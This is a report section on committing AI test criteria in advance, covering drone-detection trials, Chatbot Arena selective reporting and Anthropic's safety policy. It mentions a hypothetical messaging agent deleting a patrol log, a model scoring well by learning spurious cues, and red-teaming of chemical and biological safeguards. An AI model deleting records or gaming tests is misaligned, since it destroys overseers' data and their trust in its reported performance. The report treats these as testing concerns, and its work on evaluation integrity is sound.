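The plan for the dusk trial requires analysts to report 175 of 200 vehicles, or 87.5 per cent. A unit whose true rate is exactly the 85 per cent threshold would pass the trial about 19 per cent of the time. If the manager instead checked the running score after each evening's 25 passes and ended the trial as soon as it reached 87.5 per cent, the same unit would have about a 47 per cent chance of passing the trial on the first evening and 54 per cent by the second, with six evenings still to come. Writing the stopping rule beforehand avoids this problem.

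Restarting a test works in a similar way. The message model has to write 299 correct messages in a row, and after each error the developer adjusts a setting and restarts the count. If the adjustments do nothing and the model fails 1 per cent of the time, it still has about an 80 per cent chance of passing within the first 3,000 messages.

Dropping hard cases can turn a failed trial into a successful one. Say the analysts report 166 of the 200 vehicles, or 83 per cent, and someone then notices that 20 of the passes took place in haze and that the analysts reported only eight of the vehicles in those passes. Excluding those passes raises the score to 158 out of 180, or 87.8 per cent, which is above the pass mark. There might even be a good argument for excluding them, if the haze came from a fire that no convoy would drive near, but nobody would have looked for that argument if the analysts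 had done well in the haze.

A developer can also test many versions and submit the best. If ten versions all lead to a true reporting rate of 85 per cent, their scores in a 200-pass trial will still differ, and the highest will average about 89 per cent. The chance that at least one version passes is about 88 per cent. The top-scoring version is no better than the other nine, and its score will probably fall once units start to use it.

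### Evidence from medicine and psychology

US heart researchers began registering their large trials in advance around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

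In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have counted as successes, not far below the 57 per cent before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. Researchers used a placebo for comparison about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons do not account for the change. Industry support was very common in the later trials, but that would tend to produce more positive results. Ordinary medical care had also improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. These two changes are harder to dismiss as explanations. Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from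 that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say their study does not support a causal conclusion.

Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that the format reduces selective publication, false positives or both. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of, which would widen the gap.

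Neither study shows that the same would happen in AI testing. Both compare groups that may have differed in other ways, and both count positive findings rather than bad decisions. Some of the fall in positive findings could come from researchers missing real effects. An AI tester usually wants to know how often a system fails, and does not need a striking result to get published. But the arithmetic of choosing among results is the same in every field, and AI testers often have far more results to choose from.

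### Selective reporting on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking that AI companies and the press follow closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

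To measure how much a company can gain by withdrawing its lower scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The margins of error on these scores ranged from 18 to 29 points, so luck could easily explain the gap between the identical copies. A company that withdrew the lower of those two scores would still have gained four places without improving its model.

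The researchers could not work out how much Meta gained because they did not have the scores of its private versions. Several of them worked for Cohere, a competitor with models on the same site, but the experiment with identical copies would give the same kind of result whoever ran it. The researchers recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three.

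A written plan can deal with this by naming the version whose score will count before anyone has seen a score. If the developer wants to test several versions, the plan can require it to report all their results, so that the office knows whether a score is the only one or the best of 27.

### Preregistration of AI experiments

The choice of version is one of many an AI tester makes. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) studied whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models with different instructions, questions, anchors and rules for handling outliers, which produced 2,430 variants of the same experiment. Depending on the variant, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented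 their agreement as a robust finding.

Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model version, the full text of the prompts and the rules for discarding responses before they collect data. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing. No single set of prompts is obviously right, so a researcher could register a range of them, along with a rule for combining the results. For the message model, the drone office might register five wordings of the instructions and judge the model by its worst result.

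Vaccaro argues that registration is useful even for inexpensive experiments, because low cost makes it easier to keep trying until something works. Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, found it hard to see the benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again. But readers who rerun the final version from published code will get the same answer without learning how many versions came before it.

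Cheap automated tests need no less planning than flights, because they are the tests in which people can most easily find the answer they want. A programme can seldom afford to fly its dusk trial five times, so expense already limits how much anyone can search for a good result, whereas the developer can run a bench test 500 times in an afternoon.

Ordinary registration is weaker for an existing language model than for a medical trial, where the data do not exist when researchers write the plan. Researchers can get data from the model in seconds, look at the results and then write a plan that predicts them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests that researchers register their analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they cannot tune their prompts to that model in advance.

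Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say whether AI had written any of 100 peer reviews, all from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models compared pairs of food diaries in which neither day was lower in calories on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, they ran it on the next model released. The false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also registered their own trial in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had produced false findings on the latest model at the time, six did not do so on the next one, Grok 4.20.

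These figures probably overstate the particular benefit of waiting for a new model. The researchers counted a false finding in the diary task whenever a model chose the second day at least 53 times in 100. A model guessing at random would do that about 31 per cent of the time. Many of the false findings may therefore have been chance results, which usually disappear in any fresh test, even one of the same model.

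A defence office cannot copy this method directly, because it needs to know about the particular model it might buy. It can get similar protection by reversing the order and using test cases that are newer than the model. The drone office did this when its testers filmed 200 clips of trucks under the new camouflage nets and never showed the clips to the developer.

Other researchers have made their plans hard to change without anyone noticing. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test of three leading models. The researchers locked the full specification in version control before generating any data, and their software stopped if a provider returned a model version other than the one in the plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, includes a question about whether developers publicly registered an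 evaluation's design, with a date, before building the evaluation.

These studies all concern the credibility of research findings. None compares the decisions of organisations that committed to criteria in advance with the decisions of those that did not, so the case for TEMPs over ad hoc testing still depends mainly on the arithmetic and on experience in other fields.

### AI developers' safety thresholds

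Leading AI companies also publish thresholds for their own models. Anthropic was the first, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained something close to the decision rule in a test plan. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had added stronger safeguards and completed a further assessment. Anthropic changed this approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans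 to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. A TEMP is much more specific, since anyone who reads the drone plan can tell what result would have counted against release. A developer that assembles its argument after testing can choose supporting evidence, and outsiders cannot know what evidence would have changed its mind.

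The threshold for automating AI research is more precise than most. Anthropic will consider it met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Outsiders can check claims against these definitions, but applying the second requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

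GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. This is reasonable, because a promise that a company will drop as soon as a competitor pulls ahead gives outsiders false confidence. A developer with a voluntary framework has no equivalent of the approver who holds a defence programme to its plan, although GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in their own rules.

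| | TEMP | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Preregistered study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion? | Mostly the users and their service, with the test team | The company | The researcher |
| Does it come before the test? | Yes, for operational tests | The thresholds do, but the choice of evaluations may not | Yes, if the researcher is honest |
| Who may change it? | The programme, with the approver's agreement | The company | The researcher, who should disclose the change |
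| Who checks? | Operational testers, and DOT&E for programmes on its list | The company, which aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports | Reviewers and readers |
| What is public? | Seldom the plan itself | Every version of the policy, and Risk Reports with some redactions | Usually the plan and the results |

Anthropic is open about its policy, but it approves its own changes.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Changes like these need careful reading because, as its models improve, a company learns more about which wording they would meet. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that let readers compare each version with the one before. To judge whether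 a change was justified, readers would also need to know what test results the company had seen when it made the change.

In February 2026 Anthropic also undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company said it would judge success by comparing the two sets of findings in a report. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The original wording is still on the page, so readers can check it against the outcome. However, the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and the company left itself to decide what that meant.

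A cautious company may well stop before any written threshold requires it to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But outsiders can judge a decision to resume much more easily if the company has said beforehand what it needs to see.

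### Grades from government testers

Government testing could supply some of the independence that company frameworks lack. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, introduced the AI Technology Evaluation platform. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If developers cannot train on the data, the grades should be harder to inflate than scores on a public benchmark.

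A grade still needs a criterion, and an agency could set one before it sees the score by recording an acceptable failure rate in a TEMP, as Pistillo and Stix propose. For some qualities, a numerical threshold may be hard to find. Pistillo and Stix point out that NIST, in its 2023 guidance on AI risk, acknowledged a lack of agreement on how to measure trustworthiness robustly and verifiably.

### Making room for open-ended testing

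Open-ended testing can find failures that nobody imagined when writing the plan. For example, a tester might drive one truck behind a herd of cattle, park another under a bridge and tow a third, and find that the model draws no box around the towed truck. The plan would have missed this failure because it had no criterion for towed trucks and none of its 400 passes included one.

Vaccaro accepts that strict advance commitment could discourage the unplanned exploration that has led to some important discoveries about models. AI developers rely heavily on this kind of exploration, and Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, has had hundreds of participants. Under Vaccaro's proposal, researchers can explore as much as they like, as long as they label the results as exploratory and then confirm the important ones in a new registered study.

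They need the second study because exploration also produces false alarms. Suppose testers try 60 unusual scenarios, with five vehicle passes in each. Even if analysts would report 85 per cent of vehicles in every scenario, there is about an 80 per cent chance that they will report two or fewer of the five in at least one scenario. A tester who looked only at that scenario would think the model had a serious weakness. Forty fresh passes in the same scenario would show whether it does. The analysts should report about 34 of the vehicles if nothing is wrong, but only about 16 if their true rate there is 40 per cent.

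Testers can learn some things without statistics. If the messaging agent deletes the patrol log once, they know that it can, and a single case may be reason enough to delay the release.

Before the main trial, the drone office could reserve two evenings and 40 hours of bench time for open-ended testing. The testers would try whatever they liked and record all of it, including the scenarios in which nothing went wrong. When they found a possible weakness, they would run fresh passes to confirm it. The users would then decide how much it mattered. If one truck in 50 is towed, a briefing for the analysts may be enough. If the enemy has started towing trucks to get them past the drone, the office needs to set a threshold for towed trucks and include them in the main trial. The approver would have to agree to both changes before that trial began.

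Discoveries during the main trial are harder to handle. The office cannot ignore them just because the model has met every written criterion, since the plan is meant to inform the decision authority, who would want to know about them. The testers could report them separately from the planned results, and any new threshold would apply to the next version. The plan could also name a safety officer with the power to halt the release immediately if a newly found failure might kill people.

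Researchers can write some of these responses in advance. In Vaccaro's example of a pilot study, the researchers will give a model more context if it gets fewer than 20 per cent of the questions right, and switch to a harder set they have already prepared if it gets more than 90 per cent right.

Unplanned results should be able to count against a model but never in its favour, because otherwise testers could search for a condition in which it happens to do well. This rule can still be unfair to developers. If testers added 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing a good model, the model would fail at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time. The developer is therefore entitled to ask for confirmation on fresh data before an unplanned failure delays its product.

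### Deviations, easy thresholds and tuning to the test

A plan gives little protection if people depart from it without saying so. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts for a language model, the researchers decided in advance to downgrade every claim to "descriptive only" if they recorded any deviation from their plan. They recorded one and applied the rule. Few defence programmes could work this way, because a single broken tracker would cancel a whole trial. Such a strict rule also gives less scrupulous people a reason to leave small deviations out of the record. A plan could instead sort deviations by their likely effect on the result, with someone other than the manager assigning each one to a category.

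People can also run the test first and write the plan afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about what they tried, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. Defence offices have better protection than a researcher's word, because they can test on new data. The drone developer could privately run its model on any clips it holds before agreeing to a threshold, but not on clips the testers haven't filmed yet.

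Committing to a threshold in advance does not raise one that is too low or add a requirement that the users left out, as the Navy left out broad-area search for the P-8A. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a risk threshold as the level above which someone must act. An official can apply this idea before approving a plan by asking which plausible result would make the office refuse the system. If nobody can name one, the threshold is too easy to meet or the office has already made its decision.

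When the measure is stated, the developer also knows what to work on. That is usually helpful, since users want better detection at dusk, but a developer can sometimes raise the score without improving the system. Singh and colleagues showed this by training one model without any data from Chatbot Arena and another on a mix that was 70 per cent Arena data. On a test set closely related to Arena, the added data raised the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it brought little benefit on other tasks.

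Something similar could happen by accident in the drone programme. Each of the ten trucks in the field trial carries a tracker with a small aerial on the cab roof. If the developer trains the next version on video from the trial, the model may learn to recognise trucks by their aerials. It would then score very well in the next trial and much worse against enemy trucks. The testers could guard against this by keeping the trial video from the developer, or by moving the trackers inside the cabs and checking whether the detection rate falls.
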